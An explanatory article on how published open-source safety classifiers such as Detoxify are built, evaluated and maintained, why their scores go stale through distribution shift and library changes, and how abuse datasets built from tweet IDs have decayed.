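# What happens to open-source safety classifiers after they are published: maintenance, adoption and staleness

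## What a published safety classifier is and how it goes out of date

A safety classifier is a model that scores text or images for harm. Websites use them to moderate comments and uploads, AI developers to filter training data, and chatbot operators to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Many are open-source in the loose sense common in machine learning, meaning that the developer uploads the trained model to a model hub (a website for sharing models, usually Hugging Face), where anyone can download and run it.

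A downloaded classifier does not change, so it should give the same post the same score in 2026 as in 2020. That helps people repeat a measurement but makes it harder to catch current abuse. Staleness is the gap between what the classifier detects and what its users now need it to detect. This gap arises because people coin new insults, moderators revise their rules, and users apply the classifier to material its developers did not consider.

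### How developers make one

Building a safety classifier starts with a definition of harm, and the common labels for harm mean different things. *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models* (Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines three definitions that annotators have used. Content is "hateful" if it expresses hatred of a group or is meant to humiliate its members, and "offensive" if its wording is hurtful or obscene. "Toxic", the label that Google's Jigsaw unit popularised, covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make people leave a discussion, so an annotator has to guess how other readers would react. Swearing between friends might count as offensive but not as hateful or toxic.

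Next the developer needs examples, and harmful ones are scarce in ordinary traffic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation model. Only 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm, so a random draw of 10,000 would contain about four. OpenAI therefore used the current version of the model to help choose examples for the next one. It drew some at random and picked others because they scored high or because they scored near 0.5, where the model was least certain.

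People then label the examples. OpenAI's team wrote detailed instructions, held regular sessions on borderline cases and audited samples of the annotators' work. Even with such checks, a label still summarizes people's opinions. Up to ten people rated each comment used to train Detoxify, a popular open text classifier, on a scale that included "Hard to Say".

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its scores roughly agree with the labels. The trained model takes a post and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone still has to choose a threshold, the score above which a post is flagged. The developer then publishes the weights, ideally with a document called a model card that states the model's purpose, training data, test results and limits.

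A classifier's score looks like a probability, and users often treat it as one. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, warn that raw scores do not in general correspond to how severe or common the harm is, or to how much annotators agreed. A threshold validated on one collection of text may work poorly on another.

### Word lists, small models, guard models and closed services

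The simplest filter is a word list, which requires no training. The image company Shutterstock uses the list *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* to keep certain terms out of its search suggestions and recommendations. A program only checks whether a term is on the list. Shutterstock acknowledges that the choice of words is subjective and varies between cultures. Anyone can add a word in seconds, but a list cannot distinguish a slur used as an insult from one quoted in a news report.

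Small text and image classifiers learn from labelled examples instead. *Detoxify*, by Hanu and Thewlis, is a typical text classifier. Each of its several trained models scores a comment separately for toxicity, threats, insults and a few other labels. Hanu and Thewlis intend it for research, for further training on carefully built datasets, and for helping moderators find harmful comments faster. They also warn that a comment containing swear words will probably score as toxic whatever the writer's tone. Image classifiers, such as nudity filters, work the same way but take pixels as input.

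A guard model is a safety classifier, usually built on a language model, that screens another language model's prompts or answers. Examples include Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Many guard models are also policy-prompted, meaning the operator supplies a written policy with each item and can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. Hartmann and colleagues see a drawback in this, because the definition of harm now depends on whoever writes the prompt, and people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions.

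A closed service keeps the weights on the provider's servers, and users send it text and get scores back. OpenAI's moderation endpoint works this way, as does Jigsaw's Perspective API, which is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The provider can retrain the model to keep up with new abuse, but may do so without telling anyone, so scores from March and September may come from different models. The provider can also shut the service down. Published weights avoid both problems, but they don't change until somebody replaces them, so they can fall behind new abuse.

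### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Every flag is either right (a true positive) or wrong (a false positive), and every harmful item that gets no flag is a false negative. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, set out the standard measures that follow from these counts:

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
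- Recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the model flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 computes this for each class separately and takes the average.

All of these depend on the threshold. Raising it reduces the number of flags, so recall falls or stays level, and precision usually rises. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

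Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless when few posts are harmful. If 1% of posts are harmful, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. AUC is also misleading, though less so, because it doesn't depend on how rare harmful posts are. It can be very high for a model whose flags are mostly wrong.

### Five causes of staleness

Write X for an input, such as a post, and Y for its correct label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of post and label occurs. It splits up in two equivalent ways:

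P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

Here P(Y) is the share of harmful and harmless posts, P(X|Y) is what posts of each kind look like, P(X) is the overall mix of posts, and P(Y|X) is the correct label for a given post. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) defines the main types of shift by which of these terms differ between the training data and the data the classifier is used on. Four of the five causes of staleness fit this scheme.

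New wording changes P(X|Y=1), the distribution of harmful posts. People adopt new slang, new targets or deliberate misspellings, so harmful posts look different while harmless posts look much the same. González and colleagues describe a closely similar case, which they call local covariate shift, in which one class is a mixture of clusters and one cluster grows. The model has seen few or no examples from the growing cluster, so its recall there is poor. The natural remedy is to label new examples and retrain the model.

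When norms change, the correct label for the same post can change too. This is concept shift, a change in P(Y|X). *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) gives the examples of a new hate speech regulation and a newspaper whose managers change the standard for restricting comments. Retraining with extra examples is not enough, because some of the old labels are now wrong and will pull the model towards the old rules. A policy-prompted classifier has an advantage because its policy can be edited without retraining, provided the classifier follows the edited policy.

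These two causes can be hard to tell apart. "Sick" used to be an insult and can now be praise. Nobody revised a rule about insults, but the correct label for the text alone has changed, so formally P(Y|X) has changed.

In prior probability shift, the share of harmful items, P(Y), changes while the distribution of content within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose a website bans its worst users and abuse drops by 90%, with the remaining abuse worded as before. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, because each is measured on posts of one class only, but precision falls. This is the only kind of shift with an easy correction. If the scores were accurate probabilities to begin with, Bayes' theorem converts them to the new share, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. The conversion requires knowing the new share. For example, a score of 0.9 from a model calibrated where half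 of all posts were harmful corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Where only 1% are harmful, those odds are divided by 99, and the corrected probability is about 8%.

Out-of-domain reuse, meaning use on other material, changes P(X) and usually other things too. In pure covariate shift, which is probably rare, the mix of posts changes but each post still deserves the same label. Markov and colleagues note that public datasets consist largely of short texts from places like Wikipedia and Twitter, whereas OpenAI's real traffic was much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. A user who moves a comment classifier onto chatbot prompts changes the format, the share of harmful items and quite possibly the definition of harm. A model can therefore be badly matched to its job on the day it is released.

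The remaining cause is change in the software around the model rather than in the joint distribution. The *Model persistence* guide for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, calls loading a model saved under a different version "entirely unsupported and inadvisable". Such a model may fail to load, or it may load but give different results, which is harder to notice. Libraries also drop support for whole formats. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5*, the new version of the main library for running models from the hub, is ending support for TensorFlow and Flax, two of the three frameworks it used to work with. Anyone with a classifier in either format must convert it or stay on old software.

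Many authors use "shift" and "drift" interchangeably. Justen and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and group new wording and a changed share as "virtual" drift. Here, temporal drift means any change over time in the material a classifier receives or in the correct label for that material.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and flags 5% of harmless posts. A forum receives 10,000 posts, of which 10% are harmful. The classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful posts and 450 of the 9,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 900 / 1,350, or about 67%.

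On a forum where 1% of posts are harmful, the same model would be far less precise. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision would be 90 / 585, or about 15%. The model has not changed, but the share of flags that are correct has fallen from two in three to less than one in six. At the 0.04% share that OpenAI found for self-harm, only about one flag in 140 would be correct.

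If a fifth of the harmful posts on the first forum switch to slang on which recall is only 30%, overall recall falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. The table shows both changes, separately and together.

| Share of posts that are harmful | A fifth of harmful posts in new slang? | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 90% | 67% | 0.77 |
| 1% | No | 90% | 15% | 0.26 |
| 10% | Yes | 78% | 63% | 0.70 |
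| 1% | Yes | 78% | 14% | 0.23 |

The drop from 90% to 78% more than doubles the number of harmful posts that get through on the first forum, from 100 to 220, and 140 of those 220 are in the new slang. If one group of abusers uses the slang against one set of victims, those victims have lost most of their protection.

The forum's flag count would also be misleading. It falls from 1,350 to 1,230, which looks like a decline in abuse. A standard correction estimates the true share of harmful posts from the flag rate, and González and colleagues give it as (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate). With the old recall of 90%, this gives (12.3% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 8.6%, although the true share is still 10%. The correction works when only the share of harmful posts changes, and it fails here because the wording changed instead. To find that out, somebody would have to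 read and label a sample of recent posts, including ones the model did not flag.

### Code, weights, documentation and re-evaluation

On Hugging Face, each model has a repository with a history of commits. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) defines a commit as a set of changes to a repository at one point in time, and a release as a stable version that developers package for others to use. A commit can change the code, configuration, documentation or weights, so a recent commit is weak evidence that the model itself is recent.

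Hanu and Thewlis's update log for Detoxify shows the difference between maintaining a classifier's code and retraining its model. Entries from December 2022, February 2024 and October 2026 cover offline loading, compatibility with newer libraries and a configuration for training on a newer base model. These changes keep the classifier running, but the last entries announcing new weights date from September and October 2021. A model can learn new wording only through retraining, so going by the log, the downloadable models have learned none since then.

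Some commits can change a classifier's scores without retraining it. In June 2021, a commit to Unitary's *toxic-bert*, the hub copy of one of the Detoxify models, corrected the activation function, the formula that turns a network's raw outputs into scores. A fix like that can change every score a user sees. Other commits add a copy of the weights in another file format, which should not change any scores, or edit the README file, which serves as the model card. Editing the model card doesn't improve detection either, but a line such as "trained on comments from before 2018, untested on chatbot prompts" might stop someone from reusing the model where it is unsuitable.

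Software engineers have long divided maintenance into corrective, adaptive and perfective work, a scheme that Castaño and colleagues trace to Swanson. Roughly, corrective work fixes faults, adaptive work keeps up with a changed environment, and perfective work improves what already functions. The adaptive category is awkward for safety classifiers because their environment includes both the libraries they run on and the language people use. Updating a classifier to run on a new version of PyTorch does not help it recognize new slurs.

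Re-evaluation means testing a published classifier again on newer or different material. It doesn't change the code or weights, and it is the only one of the four activities that measures how stale a model has become. It needs fresh examples and people to label them, which makes it much more expensive than a compatibility fix. Hartmann and colleagues point out that research grants are poorly suited to this work, because a tool that needs new validation whenever language changes has no natural end date. Re-evaluation may also go unrecorded in the repository, because outsiders often do it and publish the results in papers. Unless someone adds those results to the model card, people who download the model will see only the original scores.

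## The first reusable text classifiers and what they were trained to detect, 2016 to 2020

Several text classifiers that people still reuse were trained on a few sets of tweets and comments that researchers labelled in the late 2010s. The researchers tested each model on examples held back from the same set, which only measures how well the model reproduces one group of annotators' labels on one kind of text. Even so, people came to treat a high score as evidence that the model would work elsewhere.

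### Tweets found with a word list

Hatebase, an online list of hate speech terms, launched in 2013 in partnership with The Sentinel Project, a Canadian nonprofit that helps communities threatened by mass atrocities. Internet users supplied the terms, and the hope was that hate speech might give early warning of violence in places such as Kenya and Myanmar. Researchers also used the list to find hateful tweets to label.

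For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) searched Twitter for a list of hate speech terms and collected 85.4 million tweets from the timelines of the 33,458 users they found. From these they drew about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowd-workers sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive language or neither. A majority of the workers labeled only 5% of the tweets hate speech and 76% offensive language. Some of the remaining tweets were in the sample only because the list included words like "bird" and "charlie".

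They then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted evidence from features such as short word sequences and sentiment scores. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but for hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, an F1 of about 0.51. The overall figure is higher because most of the tweets were in the offensive class, where the model did well. Anyone who reused it to find hate speech would get more wrong flags than right ones, even on tweets that contained a listed term.

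The model's errors depended on which words a tweet contained. It often missed hateful tweets without common slurs, and it flagged people who were quoting rap lyrics. It also reproduced the annotators' tendency to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive, so it would have disappointed users who expected "hate speech" to include misogyny.

A year earlier, Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy had published another Twitter dataset with a different definition of hate speech, so the same tweet could count as hate speech in one dataset and not in the other. According to Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues, Waseem and Hovy's definition listed specific behaviours, such as using a slur or seeking to silence someone. All the tweets labelled racist came from nine accounts, so a model could do well on them by learning how nine people wrote. Davidson and colleagues complained that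 this dataset, like others of the time, did not separate hate speech from offensive language.

Hatebase retired in 2022, deleting its user data and leaving its website as a browsable archive. The repository for Davidson and colleagues' model, called *hate speech and offensive language*, is also not actively maintained, according to its README, and its owner will accept no proposed changes. The code is in Python 2.7, which is long obsolete. Even so, Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues counted more than 2,900 citations of the model's paper by July 2024.

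### Wikipedia comments and three competitions

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, working at the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw, avoided the word-list problem in *Ex Machina* (2016). They started from 63 million comments left on English Wikipedia's discussion pages between 2004 and 2015. They drew 37,611 at random, of which 0.9% were personal attacks. To get more attacks, they added 78,126 comments by users whom moderators had blocked for attacking others, and 16.9% of these were attacks. At least ten crowd-workers judged each comment.

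Their best model had an AUC of about 0.97, which matched the pooled judgment of three crowd-workers. On a random sample of comments, though, precision and recall were both 63% at the threshold they chose, so more than a third of the comments it flagged were not attacks, and it missed more than a third of the attacks.

The crowd-workers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect, was 0.45. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledged that their 4,053 annotators might see personal attacks differently from Wikipedia's community. They also noted that people could apply their model beyond Wikipedia because it used only a comment's text, not its author's history, but they reported no tests on other sites.

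Jigsaw, which already offered toxicity scores through its Perspective API, sponsored three competitions on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where people compete to build the most accurate model. In the first, in 2018, entrants built models to score Wikipedia comments on six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity-based hate.

The second competition, in 2019, responded to a fault in Perspective. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* reports that "I am a gay black woman" had received a toxicity score of 87%. The new competition used comments from the Civil Comments service and scored entries partly on bias. One of the measures, computed for each identity group, was the AUC on only the harmless comments that mentioned the group and the toxic comments that did not. A model that treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity ranks many of these harmless comments above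 toxic ones, which lowers its score. In the third competition, in 2020, entrants had to build a multilingual model from English training data.

The competitions rewarded small gains on a fixed test set, and the best entry in the first competition reached an AUC of 0.989. High scores like this encouraged people to reuse classifiers. For example, Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues found that someone had built a web application on a hate speech model by Sai Saketh Aluru and others to look for hateful content in Portuguese election manifestos. The model had been trained on a mixture of datasets with different definitions of hate.

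### Detoxify

The winning competition entries were hard to reuse because they averaged the scores of many models. In *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a 2021 article in Scientific American, Laura Hanu, James Thewlis and Sasha Haco of the content-moderation company Unitary reported that they could not find any trained models that competitors had released. So they built Detoxify, with one model per competition that a programmer could load in one line of code.

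Each model starts as a language model that has learned general patterns from unlabelled text, and becomes a classifier through further training on the competition's comments. BERT is Google's language model from 2018. RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa are later versions from Facebook, and XLM-RoBERTa covers 100 languages. The scores below are those Hanu and Thewlis report, multiplied by 100.

| Detoxify model | Built on | Competition data | What the score measures | Detoxify | Best entry |
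|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | BERT | 2018, Wikipedia | Mean AUC over six labels | 98.64 | 98.86 |
| unbiased | RoBERTa | 2019, Civil Comments | AUC combined with bias measures | 93.74 | 94.73 |
| multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa | 2020, both sources | AUC for toxicity only | 92.11 | 95.36 |

The scores in the three rows use different measures and test sets, so they don't show that the original model is the best. The unbiased model also has a label for sexually explicit comments and nine identity labels that record which groups a comment mentions. The multilingual model returns the same categories as the unbiased one, but the competition tested only its toxicity score, so the reported results don't measure how well it recognizes, for example, a threat in Turkish.

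The multilingual model covers English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian. Its AUC ranges from 89.2 for Italian to 97.2 for Turkish, with no separate figure for English. The training data for the six other languages was translated from English comments. Translation can preserve insults that English speakers use, but the translated comments are unlikely to include insults that exist only in Italian, for example.

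Detoxify's developers warned in the Scientific American article that, despite the models' high scores, they would probably fail on unfamiliar kinds of toxic language. The developers also gave an example in which removing "stupid" from "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" lowered its toxicity score from 99.7% to 0.05%. The models do detect more than rude words, since "Women are not as smart as men" scored 91% in Unitary's launch article.

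Hanu and Thewlis warn that this sensitivity to profanity could produce bias against vulnerable minorities. Davidson and colleagues had described one way this could happen. Some African Americans use a variant of a racist slur in everyday conversation, and a model that flags the word regardless of tone will flag those conversations. The name "Unbiased" therefore overstates what the second model achieves, and the developers say that all three models are still likely to show some bias.

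### New code, old weights

Detoxify's update log lists no new weights after October 2021. The release notes, which the open-source index Ecosyste.ms reproduces in *Recent Releases of detoxify*, show that Unitary released the first weights in late 2020 and added smaller versions of the original and unbiased models in January 2021. Unitary replaced the unbiased model that September and the multilingual model by October. The notes list no replacement for the full-size original model.

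Even the 2021 replacements were not trained on newer language. Unitary trained the new unbiased model on data from the first two competitions together, and the new multilingual model on translations of both. This training raised the unbiased model's score from 93.64 to 93.74 and the multilingual model's from 89.71 to 92.11. The October release also renamed the original model's "identity_hate" output to "identity_attack", without changing what the model detected.

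Some complaints about detection stayed open while the developers updated the code. Ecosyste.ms' *unitaryai/detoxify issues and pull requests* lists an issue that Hanu herself opened, "Detoxify doesn't work well on Emojis", as still unresolved more than three years later. Requests for Dutch and Japanese were also unresolved.

Automated maintenance ratings do not reflect this difference between code and weights. The project scored 0 out of 10 for maintenance on a scorecard that Ecosyste.ms holds for August 2025, because it had one commit and no issue activity in 90 days. The developers were changing the repository again by January 2026, so a new score might well be higher even though the weights are the same.

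The Hugging Face model card for Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, which had 74,822 downloads in a month, carries a warning that the hub's models give different results from the Detoxify library. It also still lists the score from before the September 2021 replacement. On the original model's page, a user called umm-maybe suggested in *Disclaimer no longer necessary?* that the discrepancy had gone and the warning could be removed. Users can't tell from the card alone whether the weights are old or only the documentation is.

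People still kept using Hanu and Thewlis's package. In one month of 2025, the Python Package Index recorded 108,395 downloads of it, and 89 public repositories depended on it. Download counts include automated requests, so the number of people who downloaded it is certainly smaller.

### What the labels respond to

In 2025 Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues tested the assumption behind this reuse, that a model described as detecting hateful, offensive or toxic content does detect it. They used 3,481 comments posted in August 2021 in response to political news on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five crowd-workers judged whether each comment was hateful, whether it was offensive and whether it was toxic. A label counted if at least three of the five applied it.

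The exercise re-created the labelling behind three models (Davidson's, Aluru's and Perspective) but did not score the models. The copy is imperfect because Davidson and colleagues had never defined "offensive" for their annotators, and the new study borrowed a definition from elsewhere. The researchers also used the three models' predictions to select comments so that about half were likely to be harmful, rather than sampling at random.

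The team then hand-coded 909 comments for features such as sarcasm, tone, threats and name-calling, and ran regressions on the 823 that were directed at someone or something. The paper presents the results as odds ratios, but the printed numbers seem to be exponentiated coefficients from a linear model. For comments labelled only hateful, the regression's constant is 1.028. As odds, that would mean a baseline of about 51%, yet only 2.6% of the comments had that label. On the linear-model reading, the natural logarithm of each number is a change in probability, so 1.028 becomes 2.8%. The table converts the main results this way, with the printed figures in brackets.

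| Feature of the comment | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | +24 points (1.277) | +27 points (1.313) | +31 points (1.368) |
| Insult | +13 points (1.137) | +12 points (1.127) | +14 points (1.151) |
| Threat | +14 points (1.154) | no clear effect | +34 points (1.411) |
| Sarcasm | no clear effect | no clear effect | +17 points (1.188) |
| Aimed at a group or individual | +29 points (1.335), weak evidence | no clear effect | +43 points (1.530) |

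Name-calling and insults raised the chance of all three labels by similar amounts, although name-calling appears in none of the definitions. An assertive comment was about 31 points less likely than an aggressive one to get the offensive label. Sarcasm counted only towards toxicity, although it doesn't appear in Jigsaw's definition.

In the last row, the estimate is larger for "toxic" than for "hateful", even though only the definition of "hateful" requires a targeted group. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues treat the estimate for "hateful" as confirmation that the label tracks attacks on groups. That seems too strong, because the result is significant only at the 10% level and the category mixes groups with individuals.

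The labels also overlapped heavily. Of the 374 directed comments with at least one label, 244 had two or three, and only 21 of the 148 hateful comments had no other label. A user who picks a "hate" model over a "toxicity" model may therefore get one that detects much the same insults.

The labels also depended on who the annotators were. The regressions included the average rate at which each comment's five annotators applied a label in general. On the same reading of the figures, if that rate was 10 points higher, the chance of a majority label rose by about 17 points for hateful, 15 for offensive and 20 for toxic. Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.5 for all three concepts, much as it had been for the Wikipedia comments. Social scientists usually want an alpha of at least 0.8, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

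### A decision tree for reuse

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues turned these findings into a decision tree with eight questions, starting with the model's definition of harm. If the definition names features that an annotator can see in a comment, such as threats or slurs, and matches what the user wants to find, the user can go straight to checking the annotation. If the definition doesn't match at all, they should look for another model.

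If the definition is vague or only partly matches the user's needs, the next question in the decision tree is whether the user can adapt the model. A Perspective user, for example, could combine its separate scores for insults, threats and profanity using their own weights, then train a new model on the result. If the user can't adapt the model, the tree allows reuse only for studying insults or name-calling, which all three labels seem to capture.

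The user still needs to know whether annotators saw the definition and, if they did, whether it contains terms that people can interpret in different ways, such as "obscene" or "likely to make readers want to leave a discussion". If it does, the user needs either instructions that explain the term or evidence of how annotators understood it. The evidence on "leave a discussion" is discouraging, because a study that Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues cite found that tweets with high Perspective scores drew more replies than others.

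The Davidson model's offensive label fails this part of the tree because the annotators had no definition of "offensive". Aluru's model has the opposite problem, since it combines several definitions. Detoxify is more likely to pass because its weights and training code are public, so a user with suitable data can retrain it. Without retraining, it keeps Jigsaw's vague definition.

Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues have not yet tested the tree with users. Its eight questions don't cover when people wrote the training comments, or include a step for labeling a fresh sample and measuring the errors. This matters for older models, which could pass every question and still miss most of this year's slang.

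## Training and test data that disappear, 2018 to 2026

A developer needs an old classifier's training examples to find out why it makes a particular mistake or to retrain it with better labels. Many abuse classifiers of the 2010s learned from tweets, and a large share of those tweets are no longer online. This gradual loss of a published dataset's records is called dataset decay.

### Why researchers shared tweet IDs

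*The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets of hateful communication from papers published up to March 2022, and 55% drew on Twitter. Twitter's developer policy generally allowed researchers to share only tweet IDs. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017) notes an exception for up to 50,000 full tweets a day. Waseem and Hovy could have shared their 16,907 tweets in full under this exception, but they shared only the IDs out of concern for privacy.

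To get the text, researchers send the IDs to Twitter's API, which programs use to request data. The API returns the tweets that are still public, and the researchers match them to the published labels. An ID stops working if the tweet's author deletes it, makes the account private or is suspended. Other datasets become unreachable when their links break. Yu and colleagues could not reach 21 of the 251 datasets that were supposedly available.

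### How quickly tweets disappear

Zubiaga measured how many tweets were still available from 30 collections about events such as Hurricane Sandy and the Brexit campaign. The collections held 147 million tweets from 2012 to 2016. In May 2016, 81.4% were still available, though some of the older collections had fallen below 70%. The remaining text looked much like the original, which is reassuring for research on public events. It is less reassuring for research on abuse, because a small class of hateful tweets could vanish from such a collection with little effect on its overall word counts.

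Later losses were heavier. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) used 3.48 million random tweets from 2020 that an archive had captured as people posted them. By October 2021, 39% were gone. Across the collections for which Twitter gave reasons, suspensions accounted for 54% of the missing tweets, deletions for 34% and private accounts for 10%. Tweets disappear fastest in the first days, then at about 0.6% a month, according to *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022).

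In *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024) checked 127,491 tweet IDs from three abuse datasets and found 45.6% unavailable. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022), which introduced a newer dataset, estimates that about 25% of its own tweets had already disappeared.

Several teams have refetched Waseem and Hovy's dataset, so its loss of tweets is unusually well documented. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) reports only about 4% of the hateful tweets missing, though its count of available tweets implies 5%. *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019) reports that almost all the racist tweets were gone. Mamo, Azzopardi and Layfield (2023), in *The myth of reproducibility*, fetched the dataset again in October 2021. The last row of the table converts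 their percentages into counts.

| Version of Waseem and Hovy's dataset | Racist | Sexist | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2016 | 1,970 | 3,378 | 11,559 | 16,907 |
| *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection*, 2019 | 17 | 2,914 | 8,239 | 11,170 |
| Mamo and colleagues, October 2021 | 12 | 2,711 | 7,642 | 10,365 |

All the tweets in the dataset's racist class came from nine accounts, so a few suspensions removed nearly all of them. Evans and colleagues found that 1,920 of the missing racist tweets belonged to suspended users.

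### Abusive tweets usually go first

Suppose a dataset has 300 hateful posts and 700 others. If half the hateful posts and a fifth of the others disappear, 150 and 560 remain, and the hateful share falls from 30% to about 21%. In general, the odds that a post is hateful are multiplied by the survival rate of hateful posts divided by that of the others, here 0.5 / 0.8.

A dataset by Founta and others, which has nearly 100,000 tweets from 2017, has also lost abusive and hateful tweets faster than others. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) reports retrieving 12,357 of the dataset's 31,985 abusive or hateful tweets and 37,091 of the 67,814 others, so the abusive or hateful share fell from 32% to 25%. The real fall may have been steeper, because the original count of other tweets seems to include spam that the researchers later dropped. By October 2021, Mamo and colleagues could retrieve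 64% of the normal tweets but 42% of the hateful and 34% of the abusive ones.

Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, checked in May 2023 how many tweets were still available from the datasets of 16 political science papers. The average was 78% for the ten ordinary datasets and 36% for the six "sensitive" ones, which covered hate speech, violence, disinformation or bots. The two groups had the same average publication year, so age does not explain the gap. Küpfer also tried to repeat a study of 215,923 violent tweets from around the 2020 US election, but only 16.5% of them were still available. The original study found that violent tweets mentioned women politicians more often, but that effect was close to zero in the remaining tweets.

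However, Elmas found that hateful tweets on controversial topics mostly survived at about the same rate as other tweets. Among tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory, the hateful share rose by 5.4 percentage points, perhaps because Twitter had removed the believers and left their angry critics. On the less controversial topic of the iPhone, 56% of hateful tweets survived, compared with 69% overall. Elmas used Perspective scores to identify hateful tweets, so these results depend on how that classifier scores hate.

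Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets also survived better than their harmless ones: 80% remained, compared with 66%. Mamo and colleagues attribute this to annotators labelling innocent tweets as sexist. Another possibility is that Twitter acted less often against sexism. Either way, which tweets remain in a dataset depends partly on which rules Twitter enforced, so researchers can't assume that tweets containing different kinds of abuse disappear at the same rate.

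### The end of free access in 2023

Until 2023, researchers could fetch the surviving tweets for free. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) calls the period that began around 2010 a "golden age" of data access. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access, and Reddit soon followed (*Navigating the Post-API Dilemma*, 2024). Twitter suspended its academic programme that June, according to Küpfer, and the replacement cost $5,000 a month.

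A cheaper tier allowed 15,000 tweets a month for $200, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023). At that rate, fetching a dataset of 100,000 tweets would take seven months and cost $1,400. *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024) points out that platforms let researchers share only IDs, and that the access needed to turn IDs back into posts has become prohibitively expensive.

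*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reports that Twitter threatened to sue researchers who did not delete their existing datasets. Küpfer notes that Twitter also cut the number of full tweets a researcher could share from 50,000 to 500 a day, and that every shared tweet must still be online.

### Retraining, audits and comparisons with old scores

Evans and colleagues ran into these losses when they set out to train a classifier on nine combined datasets. They discarded a set of "benevolent" sexist tweets, such as backhanded compliments, which had only 2,411 of its 7,210 entries left, 1,780 of them retweets. Waseem and Hovy's dataset had only 12 racist tweets left, so they dropped the racism label and used the dataset only for sexism. A developer who trained on the remaining tweets without checking them could get a model that was poor at recognizing racism. A test set drawn from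 the same tweets would hardly reveal the problem, because it would also contain almost no racist tweets.

Missing records can also change the test score of an unchanged classifier, because precision depends on the share of harmful posts in the test set. On the 300 hateful and 700 other posts above, the model from the earlier forum example (90% recall, 5% of harmless posts flagged) has a precision of 89% and an F1 of 0.89. On the surviving posts, its precision falls to 83% and its F1 to 0.86. These figures assume that posts disappear at random within each class. If moderators caught the most blatant abuse first, the surviving hateful posts are harder to recognize, so the model's recall also drops and its scores fall further.

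For this reason, Evans and colleagues called any comparison with published results on Waseem and Hovy's dataset invalid. They could compare results on Davidson and colleagues' dataset, which includes the text of the tweets. Their model's F1 was 0.8, against the original 0.9.

Sharing the text would therefore solve much of the problem, and Evans and colleagues recommend Founta's method of putting the text and the IDs in separate files. But people who delete a tweet can't remove it from the dataset. Küpfer suggests publishing a scrambled version of the text that cannot be turned back into words. That might let others check a word-frequency analysis, but annotators could not relabel the tweets, and the scrambled text could not be used with a language model such as BERT. Saved outputs can help in some cases, such as the Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets that Hartmann and colleagues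 released ahead of the service's closure.

### Test sets that wear out through use

A test set can lose value as evidence even if every record survives. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) call a version of this problem "dataset decay" in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, but "benchmark wear" is a clearer name because no data goes missing.

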